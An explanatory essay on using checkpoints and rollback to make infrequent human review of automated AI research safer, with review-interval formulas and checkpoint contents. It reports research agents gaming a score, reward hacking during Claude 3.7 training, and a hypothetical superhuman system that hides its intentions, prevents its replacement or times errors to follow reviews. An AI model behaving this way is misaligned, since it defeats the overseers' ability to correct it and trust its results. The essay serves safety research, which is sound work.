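# Checkpointing and rollback as a way to make infrequent review of automated AI research safer

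## Why people review automated AI research less often, and what rollback offers

Checkpointing means saving a copy of a computation's state so that work can restart from the copy if something goes wrong. Rollback means returning to that copy and discarding whatever came after it. Database engineers have relied on both for decades, and teams that train large AI models save checkpoints throughout a run in case hardware fails. Now that AI systems do a sizeable part of AI research, checkpointing and rollback could also serve as a safety measure for research that people check only occasionally.

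### What an automated research programme does

An automated research programme is a set of AI agents that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human involvement between checks. Each agent is a language model that can use computers and tools such as a code editor, and that acts over many steps without waiting for instructions.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a small programme of this kind. Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a capable model under a much weaker teacher without reducing it to the teacher's level. Each copy had a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), a shared forum for findings, storage for code, and a remote server that scored its ideas. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does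 as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of work in total and cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring, and pointed each agent towards a different, deliberately vague starting point. The agents proposed the hypotheses, wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

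Some of them also cheated. On mathematics tasks one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent found that it could run the program against tests and read off the result. The researchers caught these entries and disqualified them. The best legitimate method then disappointed in a different way: on Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production training system, it gave no statistically significant improvement. (The researchers tried only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence against the approach as a whole.)

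Nine agents is a small number by current standards. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at once in August 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where the company also estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

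"Led" here refers to a level on a scale by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, the AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). More than 90% of the work that Anthropic measured was at the next level down, "AI collaborates", or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

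The 26% figure is a rough estimate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so a Claude model was grading Claude's own share of the work. Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to attribute to lenient grading, unless the leniency changed a great deal over the same months.

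### Why review falls behind

Here, a review means a person examining the programme's results and direction with the power to stop, change or undo them. Reading a weekly summary without that power does not count. The review interval is the time between one review and the next. A person who reviewed the work of the nine agents above once a week could have seen their five-day project only after it had finished.

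*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much more AI agents could write than people could read. If 10,000 agents each produced about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a second, together they would produce 10⁷ tokens a second, or roughly 10¹² a day. A team of 1,000 people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through 6 × 10⁸ words a week, or a little under 10⁸ a day on average. The agents would therefore write about ten thousand times as much as the people could read.

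That ratio depends mostly on the number of agents and how fast each one writes. The speed is based on a throughput figure for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips running a model with 400 billion parameters. Lermen also assumes that when one agent sits idle waiting for a result, another uses the hardware, and that enough computing power remains for the experiments themselves. Counting one token as one word exaggerates the gap slightly, since a token is usually a bit shorter than a word. Idle time could matter far more, because training runs take hours and an agent that waits for one writes nothing. But even if the agents wrote for only one per cent of the day, they would still produce a hundred times as much as the readers could read. The estimate also understates the gap in one way, because 250 words a minute is a speed for reading prose, and verifying an experiment is slower.

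The Anthropic figures also allow a cross-check that does not depend on tokens. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If 1,000 people had split the job of reviewing them and worked eight hours every day that month, each would have had to judge more than one decision per second.

Lermen expects the gap to widen to about a million to one by September 2030 if the number of agents grows in step with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months. This forecast extrapolates a trend four years ahead, so it is uncertain.

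AI research also progresses further between reviews than it used to. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week examination of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the doubling is about right, a monthly review now has to cover what used to be two months of progress.

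Lermen's ratio means that people see only a very small part of what agents write, and that something other than a person usually selects it. This does not prove that oversight must fail. The head of a laboratory has never read each student's notebook line by line, and most of what agents write seems to be scratch work that no one needs to see.

At Anthropic, automated monitors do much of the review of AI agents' work. IT之家 reports that one system checks agents' actions before they take effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. Another reviews completed work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

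Code review has followed the same trend. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it concedes that lines of code overstate the real gain. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace with Claude. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because capable engineers had missed all of those bugs, but about two thirds would still have been left to discover later.

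A laboratory in this position can slow its agents to the speed of its reviewers, which gives up much of what it wanted from automation, or it can let the agents keep working and review the work less often. Anthropic appears to be moving towards less frequent review. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic has reached a stage of AI adoption at which people manage by exception, and is pushing towards one in which Claude itself starts most of the agents.

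### What rollback would add

Suppose a programme saves a checkpoint every night and a researcher reviews its work every Monday. On Tuesday afternoon, an agent rewrites a data-loading script and accidentally puts some of the test answers into the training data. Nothing crashes, and no monitor raises an alert, because the only symptom is a rise in scores, which looks like progress. This is a silent error, one that triggers no alarm when it happens and that people find later or never. Over the next few days, other agents build on the improved scores. The following Monday, the researcher investigates the jump in scores and traces it to the script, after a detection delay of six days.

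Without saved copies, the researcher has to untangle a week of changes by hand. If copies were saved, the researcher can go back to the one from Monday night, which predates the faulty script. Once someone has checked that this copy is free of the leak, it counts as a known-good state, and the programme can restart from it. Restarting discards all the work done since Monday night, including any that was sound.

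The proposal is therefore to tolerate late reviews if people can undo whatever has happened since the last one. A person who approves each step in advance has to catch a mistake before it happens, but if the step is reversible, a reviewer only has to find the mistake while going back still helps. A late review then wastes computing time instead of allowing lasting damage, which is an attractive trade for a laboratory with plenty of computing power and few reviewers.

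### States, artifacts and decisions

Research leaves behind different kinds of things, and they cannot all be undone in the same way.

A state is the programme's code and files, its agents' working context, and the weights of any model in training (the numbers that training adjusts), as they were at one moment. Restoring a state means copying these back from a checkpoint. If the copy is complete, the restored files match the old ones bit for bit, so the only practical question is what the checkpoint included.

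An artifact is a finished product that others can use, such as a paper, a dataset or a trained model. Restoring the programme's own files does not remove copies that others already have. To take an artifact back, someone has to withdraw it and then find out what other people or agents have made from it. Bodkin and colleagues note that when flaws in research work carry over into a trained model, fixing them means retraining the model, and that such flaws may never be detected.

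A decision is a research direction that people or agents adopted on the strength of a result. Bodkin and colleagues similarly define the unit of work for their proposed audits as whatever changes an organisation's "products or beliefs". A checkpoint cannot restore earlier beliefs. If Anthropic had looked at the score of 0.97, skipped the production test, and moved a dozen researchers and their computing budget onto the winning method, the decision would have been a poor one even though the files were in order and the score was genuine. Loading last month's checkpoint would not reverse it. Somebody would have to reopen the question and reassign the people, and the months spent on the method would be lost.

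The leaked test answers could do damage at each of these levels. They corrupt the training files, which restoring a checkpoint repairs. They may also be in a dataset that another team copied on Thursday. On Friday, someone may have dropped a competing method because its accurate scores looked poor next to the inflated ones. That last loss is easy to miss because an abandoned method produces no further results that could look wrong.

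### What has to go right

Rollback can replace earlier review only if someone notices the error, its effects stay contained, and someone able to roll back does so. For example, a laboratory with a perfect set of checkpoints may never use them because its scores look excellent and nobody notices the error.

The nine-agent experiment is only limited evidence that reviewers will notice problems. The researchers caught agents gaming the score, but they had few enough agents to inspect and were working on a problem chosen because it had a single objective measure of success. Anthropic itself says that most problems in alignment research (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) are much less tidy. Gaming is also likely to be harder to notice when people read fifty transcripts a week from 30,000 agents, even if the monitors choose the fifty well.

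Containment was also comparatively easy there because the agents worked in sandboxes on small models. An agent that can send messages, publish a result or pass a dataset to another team can cause an irreversible effect, one that remains after someone restores the saved state.

Rollback requires a person with the authority to discard work and the willingness to use it. Bodkin and colleagues would not leave the decision to the team concerned. Under their scheme, which no laboratory has tried yet, auditors test whether the people responsible understand what they have built, and repeated failures oblige the laboratory to roll back the affected releases. Rollback also requires a system that does not prevent it. Lermen observes that developers today expect to be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain or pause, but argues that a strongly superhuman system with the wrong aims might misrepresent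 its intentions and prevent its own replacement, so that none of those options would clearly remain. Lermen offers this as a sketch of a possible failure in systems well beyond present ones. It is the hardest case for the proposal, because the people in charge could know of the error and have an intact copy, yet still be unable to restore it.

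## How the ability to undo changes the best review interval

A laboratory that can undo whatever its agents did since the last review can review less often. How much less often depends on the effort a review takes, the frequency of errors, the reviewers' chance of finding them, and the damage that remains after a rollback. People who run large computers have studied a similar trade-off since the 1970s, and their formulas apply to automated research with a few changes. The argument for relying on reversibility comes from AI alignment research.

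### Low stakes and bumpers

In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "low-stakes" setting, where no handful of decisions by an AI system matters much. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets a new kind of situation, but developers keep training it on the decisions it actually faces, so its behaviour improves before the damage adds up to much. The setting rules out by assumption any AI system that can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, since either would do lasting harm before retraining took effect.

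Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most harm that one bad decision can do if the system behaves well from then on. Let L be the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before training takes them into account. Over N decisions, the goal is to fall short of a well-aligned system by no more than a constant times ρL√N. A hundred times as many decisions raise this limit only tenfold, so the allowed average shortfall per decision shrinks as N grows. The product ρL is the most harm the system can do before retraining, and the bound is useful only if that harm is small compared with everything at stake. Ordinary training methods provably meet a bound of this kind when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, so Christiano has only informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

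Christiano uses the setting to simplify the problem of choosing a good training objective. Rollback is meant to make the assumption true in practice. Longer review intervals raise L, the number of decisions that pass before anyone corrects them. Checkpoints and limits on outside actions lower ρ, because a bad decision then wastes computing time and little else. If ρ falls to a tenth of its former value, L can grow tenfold without increasing the possible damage before correction.

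Low stakes do not guarantee a good outcome, though. Christiano's argument depends on a training signal that reliably distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. Without one, he warns, the situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. A research programme could go wrong in this way if its reviewers approved a long series of slightly wrong results and so never reversed them, even though every step was reversible.

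*Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025), an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, applies a similar idea to training models. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt to align a model will succeed. He therefore proposes that developers train the model as well as they can and audit it at several points, using many largely independent methods. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the finetuning (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour) as far as necessary, change something and try again. Monitoring after release gives them more chances to notice problems and repeat this process.

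Anthropic has already done this on a small scale. It evaluated partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found signs of reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, on coding tasks. It then adjusted its finetuning, which partly fixed the problem.

Bowman's plan assumes that some known technique would expose a dangerously misaligned model before it caused unrecoverable harm. Rollback in research likewise depends on discovering a problem before it does lasting damage. Even then, recovery may be expensive, because each new attempt can mean discarding a large part of a costly training run. A warning sign may also be ambiguous, so experts have to decide whether it reflects a harmless mistake or a pattern that justifies rolling back.

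### Errors that show at once

The oldest version of the calculation is about machines that crash. A crash is obvious, so the only question is how often to save. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, μ the average time between errors, and T the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the running time. An error strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work, so errors waste a further fraction T/(2μ). The total waste is

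C/T + T/(2μ).

Frequent saving makes the first term large, and infrequent saving makes the second one large. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2Cμ).

J. W. Young published this formula in 1974. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues give a short derivation and example figures from their work at the chip company NVIDIA. With one failure an hour and a save that delays the computation by one second, the best interval is 1.41 minutes. If the save takes 30 seconds, the best interval is 7.74 minutes. The save takes thirty times as long, but the best interval is only about five and a half times as long.

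Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues point out in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* that the formula is an approximation. It works well when T is much shorter than μ, because two errors then rarely fall between consecutive checkpoints.

### Errors that only a review finds

Many research errors, like the leaked test answers in the earlier example, are silent, so the programme keeps building on them until a reviewer finds them.

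Let V be the cost of a review and S the review interval. It helps to measure every cost in days of the programme's work. V = 0.2 then means that a review costs as much as a fifth of a day's research, either because the agents wait for it or because the reviewers' time is worth that much. Suppose the laboratory saves one checkpoint after each successful review. Wherever in the interval an error falls, the only copy to return to is the one from the previous review, so the laboratory loses the whole interval S instead of half of it. The cost per day is

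(V + C)/S + S/μ,

which is smallest at

S = √((V + C)μ).

Unlike Young's formula, this one adds the time a review takes to the time saving takes, and it has no factor of 2 because each error now destroys twice as much work. In *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014) use the same arrangement for large computations. They verify the results just before each checkpoint, so every saved copy is known to be good as long as the verification is reliable.

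Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested the square-root law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps in which each answer fed into the next, and it got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. At fixed intervals, a program checked the result and, if it was wrong, sent the model back to the last accepted checkpoint. The researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work and predicted in advance which interval would require the least total work in each case. Among the intervals they tried, the best were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as predicted, so the best interval doubled each time the work assigned to a check quadrupled. This is good support for the formula, but the conditions were easy because the check never made a mistake, the work it required was assigned rather than measured, and the longest interval was the whole chain.

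Zhao and colleagues also derive an exact version of the formula. If a review takes 0.2 days, an error occurs every 90 days, and checkpoints take no time, the square-root approximation gives a review interval of 4.2 days and the exact version gives 4.1. Few laboratories will know their error rate precisely enough for this difference to matter.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first ran a preliminary study in which they watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. People usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it did not, searched the history for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The researchers then wrote an algorithm that places checks so as to minimise the total time. In a second study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played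 a cooking game. They finished 13.54% sooner with the algorithm's checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the algorithm's checks. This suggests that the trade-off holds for human time as well as for computing time, but the tasks were short and had clear right answers, so the result is little help in deciding how many days to leave between research reviews.

#### Reviews that take longer when there is more to read

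The formulas so far assume that every review takes the same effort, but a reviewer who returns after a month has more to read than one who returns after a day. Suppose a review takes a fixed effort V plus a certain amount for each day's work it covers. The second part averages out to the same daily effort at any interval, so it barely affects which interval is best. Only the fixed part favours waiting, and it consists of pausing the agents, assembling the results, and remembering what the project was about. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for their agents, showing that if a check has no fixed part and its effort simply grows with the number of steps, the best policy is to check every step.

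If reviewers read the same share of the work each time, switching from weekly to monthly review saves only the fixed time that each extra review takes, however much work it covers. To save much more time, they have to read a smaller share of a longer stretch of work, which makes them likely to miss more.

Reviews may take more effort as a project grows, because each one has to cover everything produced so far. Luo and Ding (2026) study this case in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. They assume that an agent drifts further from what a person wants the longer it works alone, and that a later review takes more effort than an earlier one. Under these and some other assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never shrink, so a person should check often at first and less often later. Luo and Ding tested this on agents that wrote literature reviews and built websites, both of which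 are single pieces of work with a definite end. A research programme could follow the same advice within each new project. Across the whole programme, equal intervals are a reasonable choice if errors arrive at a steady rate and reviews take about the same effort.

#### More checkpoints between reviews

Saving more often between reviews lets a laboratory keep more of the work it did before an error. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculate how much work is lost depending on where the error occurs. Suppose k evenly spaced checkpoints divide the review interval into k segments. An error in the last segment means redoing that segment, and an error in the first means redoing all k. On average the laboratory redoes (k + 1)/2 segments, or a fraction (k + 1)/(2k) of the interval. With one checkpoint this is the whole interval,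 with seven it is four sevenths, and with very many it approaches a half.

(The same paper covers the reverse arrangement, with several verifications per checkpoint. There the printed formula for the waste has a stray factor of one half, although the losses it adds up are correct. Anyone who uses it for one verification per checkpoint will get an interval about 41% too long.)

If checkpoints cost next to nothing and someone can tell which is the last clean one, the cost per day becomes V/S + S/(2μ), and the best interval is

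S = √(2Vμ).

This is √2 times √(Vμ), the best interval with a single free checkpoint per review. More frequent checkpoints alone can therefore lengthen the best review interval by at most about 41%. Seven checkpoints per interval already lengthen it by 32%.

Finding when the error happened can use up some of that gain. In the analysis by Aupy and colleagues, nobody knows when it happened, so the operators run a full verification on older and older copies until they reach a clean one. Extra checkpoints then help only if saving takes much less time than verifying. When a verification takes 100 seconds and a save takes 6, the best pattern has three checkpoints per verification and brings little improvement. When they take 300 and 60 seconds, the best pattern has two checkpoints per verification. A binary search, which tests the middle copy and then halves the range each time, would reduce the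 work.

Research reviewers can often work out quickly when a problem began. Once they know that a particular script leaked the test answers, for example, they can search the old copies for that script, which takes far less time than reviewing each copy from scratch. A gradual change in how agents judge their own results would be much harder to date.

### When some damage remains

None of these formulas covers damage that survives a rollback or a research review that misses the error. The following extension adds both. It is an unpublished illustration with invented numbers.

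Let d be the probability that a review catches an error that is there to find. The error begins, on average, S/2 before the next review. If each review has the same independent chance of success, the error needs 1/d reviews on average before someone catches it, so it lasts for a further 1/d − 1 intervals after the first review. Its average lifetime is

S/2 + (1/d − 1)S = S(1/d − 1/2).

When reviews always succeed, this is half an interval. When they succeed half the time, it is one and a half.

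For every day that the error survives, the programme does a day's work that it will later discard. The error also causes irreversible effects at a rate of q a day, each of which costs the equivalent of H days' work. Each undetected day therefore costs 1 + qH. With cheap, frequent checkpoints and one error every μ days, the cost per day is

V/S + (S/μ)(1/d − 1/2)(1 + qH),

and the best interval is

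S = √(Vμ / ((1/d − 1/2)(1 + qH))).

With q = 0 and d = 1, this reduces to √(2Vμ). The table gives values for a review that takes 0.2 days and one serious silent error every 90 days. The last column gives the total loss from reviews, discarded work and lasting damage.

| Chance that a review catches the error (d) | Lasting damage per undetected day, in days' work (qH) | Best review interval | Total cost as a share of the programme's work |
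|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 days | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 4.2 days | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 days | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 days | 12% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 day | 38% |

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to q. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two had external effects. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Someone can probably rename the account again, which leaves the message as the only irreversible effect. A laboratory that checked such messages before they were sent could bring q close to zero and let the other 97 actions run freely.

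Greater reversibility lengthens the interval, but only as a square root. Cutting the lasting damage tenfold, from 10 to 1, takes the interval from 1.8 days to 4.2, which is 2.3 times as long. Removing the rest takes it to 6.0 days, and there the gain from reversibility ends. Even a programme whose every effect can be undone needs regular review, because it keeps spending its time on work that it will have to throw away. After that, the laboratory can wait longer only if errors become rarer or reviews catch more of them. (The interval also grows if reviews become more expensive, but nobody would count that as progress.)

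Missed errors affect the best review interval about as much as moderate lasting damage does. If reviews catch an error half the time instead of always, the error lasts three times as long on average. This changes the interval as much as going from no lasting damage to two days' worth for every day an error goes undetected. A laboratory with well-contained agents and inattentive reviewers may therefore gain more from better reviews than from more containment.

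Christiano's bound allows a tenfold longer delay when harm per decision falls tenfold. The square root allows a smaller increase because it minimizes total loss, including wasted work, while the bound limits only lasting damage. In the first row of the table, where qH is 10, an average error does lasting damage worth nine days' work before the review. If the laboratory accepted that much damage and reduced qH to 1, it could wait 18 days between reviews. But it would waste so much research on undetected errors that the total loss would be 21%, compared with 9% at the best interval of 4.2 days.

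A laboratory does not need to hit the best interval exactly. Reviewing every seven days instead of every six increases the work lost by about 1%, and waiting twice as long as the best interval increases it by 25%. Misjudging the lasting damage is more serious. If a laboratory believes everything is reversible and reviews every six days when qH is actually 10, it loses 40% of its work, compared with 22% at the best interval for that qH.

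Growth in the programme also shortens the best review interval. With ten times as many agents making errors at the same individual rate, μ falls from 90 days to 9. If a review also takes ten times the effort, V is still 0.2 days of the larger programme's work, and the best interval for fully reversible work falls from 6.0 days to 1.9. This assumes that each error forces the whole programme to roll back. A laboratory that can find and discard only the affected work loses much less.

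### How many checkpoints to keep

All of this assumes that a clean checkpoint still exists when someone finds the error. A long detection delay makes that less certain, but Aupy and colleagues proved that it does not change how often to save. They were correcting an earlier paper by Lu, Zheng and Chien, who had added the average delay to μ in Young's formula. If the delay has a fixed average length, each error wastes that much extra work on average however the checkpoints are spaced, so the best spacing is still √(2Cμ). The proof is exact when errors and delays follow exponential distributions, and the result is a good approximation for other distributions if the delay is short compared with μ. The proof also assumes that the operators can identify the last valid checkpoint.

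Saxena and colleagues disagree. They conclude that when the delay is longer than the usual checkpoint interval, the best interval rises to slightly more than the delay. Their formula counts how many whole intervals fit into the delay and rounds down. Once the interval is a little longer than the delay, the count falls to zero and the delay appears to cost nothing, even though the computer still has to redo the work it did in that time. The jump comes from the rounding, so the result of Aupy and colleagues is the one to rely on. (For reviews, the delay does affect the best interval, because the interval itself largely determines the delay.)

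Both groups agree that one saved copy is too few, since it may already contain the error. Aupy and colleagues calculate the risk for a machine that keeps its three newest checkpoints during a ten-day run. Errors occur every 8.76 hours on average and take an average of about 17 minutes to detect. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the chance that an error goes undetected until all three checkpoints contain it is 1 in 2,617. If a save takes one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the chance rises to about 1 in 2.

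Faster saving made recovery much less certain because three closely spaced copies cover less time. The operators could space the copies about 111 minutes apart, which reduces the risk of failed recovery to 1 in 10,000 but raises the waste from just under 10% of the machine's time to 15%. If they have the storage, they could instead keep more copies, which reduces the risk without adding to the waste.

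For a research programme, the copies have to go back further than the oldest error that reviewers are likely to find. The chance that an error goes undetected through k reviews is (1 − d)ᵏ. If d is 0.5, seven reviews reduce it to 0.8%, so at the 3.5-day interval in the table, the copies have to cover about 24 days. If d is only 0.2, it takes 21 reviews to get below 1%. The best interval, assuming no lasting damage, is then 2 days, so the copies have to cover six weeks.

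Nightly copies of code cost little to keep for that long, but copies of large models take up a lot of storage. A laboratory can cover a long period with few copies by spreading them out. *Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees* (Bringmann, Doerr and colleagues, 2013) studies how to do this when the only possible move is to replace an old copy with the current state. The copies can't stay evenly spaced, because the history keeps getting longer, but with fewer than 60 copies, the paper's methods always keep the longest gap below 1.55 times the even spacing. After 140 days, for example, 13 evenly spaced copies would be 10 days apart, and these methods would keep the longest gap below 15.5 days. Keeping the 13 newest nightly copies instead would cover less than two weeks.

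Their guarantee treats every past moment as equally important, but reviewers who catch half of all errors at the first opportunity will need recent copies much more often than old ones. A sensible compromise is to keep every nightly copy for a few weeks and progressively fewer of the older ones.

### Where the formula stops working

The first difficulty is that some effects are so harmful that H has no sensible value. If an agent leaks a dangerous model's weights or gives someone the means to cause mass harm, no number of days' work makes up for it. One can still use a very large H and a very small q, but the answer then depends on a guess. With a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of an effect that does harm equal to a million days' work, qH is 100 and the best interval is 0.6 days. If the true chance is ten times lower, the best interval is 1.8 days. Christiano divides alignment into the low-stakes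 problem and the handling of catastrophes, and this calculation applies only to the first. A laboratory needs to prevent potentially catastrophic actions or approve each one in advance, whatever the review interval.

Errors also follow a different pattern from random hardware faults. Uneven error rates alone may have little effect on the formula's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that their model's error rate varied sharply along a chain, yet their forecast of 24.4 cost units for a four-step interval was close to the measured 24.2. Errors with a common cause are a bigger problem because a constant μ does not describe them. For example, thousands of agents that run on the same model may misread the same instructions in the same week.

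A retry after rollback may not be independent of the first attempt. A computer that returns to its last checkpoint after a memory fault will probably not suffer the same fault again, but agents that misunderstood a benchmark will probably misunderstand it again if someone restarts them from an earlier copy without changing anything else. Bowman's loop requires developers to change the training before they retry, but each pass still selects slightly for models that the audits fail to catch. With excellent versions of all the audits in the essay, Bowman thinks a developer could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of passes could let a misaligned model through. A laboratory would run the same risk in research if it rolled back every result that failed review and kept the first one that passed.

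Bowman limits the proposal to early systems at about the level of human experts, and expects its main assumptions to fail for systems that reason far better than people. A system that made errors deliberately could also make them just after a review, and each error would then last twice as long as the average that the formula assumes when d = 1.

The formula is least reliable when d is close to zero. It then gives a very short review interval, because it assumes that each review is an independent chance to catch the error. But a reviewer who does not understand a flaw one week is unlikely to recognise it the next. Suppose that reviewers catch half of all errors at the first review and can never catch the other half. Measured at the first review, d is 0.5, as before, but 50% of errors survive seven reviews, compared with 0.8% if the reviews were independent. Neither more frequent reviews nor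 older checkpoints will reduce that share.

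## Saving and restoring code, agents and their working environment

The formulas for the best review interval assume that restoring a checkpoint returns the programme to its earlier state. But a checkpoint contains only what somebody arranged to save, and agents change many other things on the machines they use.

### The simplest case: one file and one score

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model. Its only checkpoints are commits, which are saved versions of the project's files in the version control system Git. The agent may edit only one file, train.py. According to programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, the agent thinks of a change, edits the file, commits it, trains a model for five minutes and checks the score. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of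 text it has not trained on, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the commit. If not, it resets the file to the last successful version. Either way, it records the result in a table and starts again.

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%. Most of the experiments ended in a reset, so rollback is a routine part of the search and doesn't require a human decision.

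The agent's instructions are a page of plain English called program.md. A guide by the software vendor Verdent quotes the rule that applies once the loop has begun: "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", because the human might be asleep. According to charleslow's summary, *karpathy/autoresearch*, if a run crashes, the agent should fix easy bugs and give up on fundamental ones. The agent can therefore run without review for as long as the person chooses to stay away.

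Such a small checkpoint is enough because almost nothing else is supposed to change. Every experiment trains a new model from scratch, so there are no half-trained weights to restore. The validation data stay fixed, and the instructions forbid the agent to edit prepare.py, which handles data and scoring. That prohibition matters more than the resets, because the loop only undoes changes that make the score worse. If the agent found a way to train on the validation text, the score would improve and the loop would keep the change.

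### A change that the commits did not show

An engineer who tried autoresearch on a rented machine describes in an O'Reilly article how the arrangement can fail. The agent ran 40 experiments overnight, keeping nine changes, discarding 28 and crashing three times. It improved the model's validation loss by 5.9%. But experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, and the engineer began reading the logs.

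The machine also ran a linter, a program that checks code and sometimes rewrites it to fit a set of rules. Each time the agent saved train.py, the linter changed one of the learning rates (which control how far each training step moves the weights) from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent set the value and committed the file, but when the experiment ran, the file on disk contained a different number. The agent checked Git's record of its edits but never the file that was run. No experiment crashed because of this, and the scores were plausible.

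The engineer estimates the loss at about four hours of computing. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because autoresearch experiments usually take five to seven minutes each, so nine would take only about an hour and all 40 less than five hours. Either the linter interfered for most of the run, and so also affected some of the nine successful changes, or the estimate is rough.

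Rolling back would not have helped. It would have restored the file with the correct 0.5, but the linter was outside the checkpoint and still running, so it would have changed the value again at the next save.

The engineer's fix is to check the file just before every experiment, which takes three lines of code. Having the training script record the settings it actually loaded would be safer still, because a command-line option or an environment variable can change a value without anyone editing the file.

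### What a complete checkpoint contains

Autoresearch can leave most of its working environment out of the checkpoint, but a larger programme has to save more because its many agents change data, install software and remember earlier work.

Code is easier to save and restore than agents or their working environment. A Git commit records the exact contents of every tracked file, but it omits uncommitted edits and untracked files. Large files such as datasets and model weights are usually untracked.

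Data therefore need their own versions. If the researcher who found the leaked test answers restored only the faulty script, the contaminated data would stay in place and the next experiment would use them. Tools such as DVC (Data Version Control) store the data separately and put a hash of them in the commit, so each version of the code points to the matching data. A file system such as ZFS can instead take a snapshot of a whole disk quickly, because the snapshot shares unchanged blocks with the live disk.

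A checkpoint should also include the configuration, meaning the settings the run actually used, and the random seeds. A seed is the starting number for the generator that decides, for example, the order of the training examples. The seed is enough to start an experiment afresh, but resuming one halfway also requires the generator's current state and the position reached in the data. Even then, two runs from the same checkpoint may differ slightly because some operations on graphics processors add numbers in a varying order.

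Installed software usually goes into a container image, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. The checkpoint should identify the image by its fingerprint, since a label such as "latest" may later point to a newer image. Drivers and hardware are not part of the image, so someone has to record them separately.

Running processes hold state in memory that no file contains. CRIU, a Linux tool, can freeze a process, write its memory to disk and start it again later. Training jobs usually write out the weights and the optimiser's running averages instead, because that is easier than freezing a process and everything it has loaded onto the graphics processor.

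Agents also have state, including their context, which is the text the model receives at each step, such as instructions, earlier actions and their results. Many systems also give agents a persistent memory of notes that carry over from one run to the next. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a complete rollback has to cover the context, the stored session history and any memory entries made since the checkpoint. If an entry remains, the agent may load it later and act on something that no longer exists.

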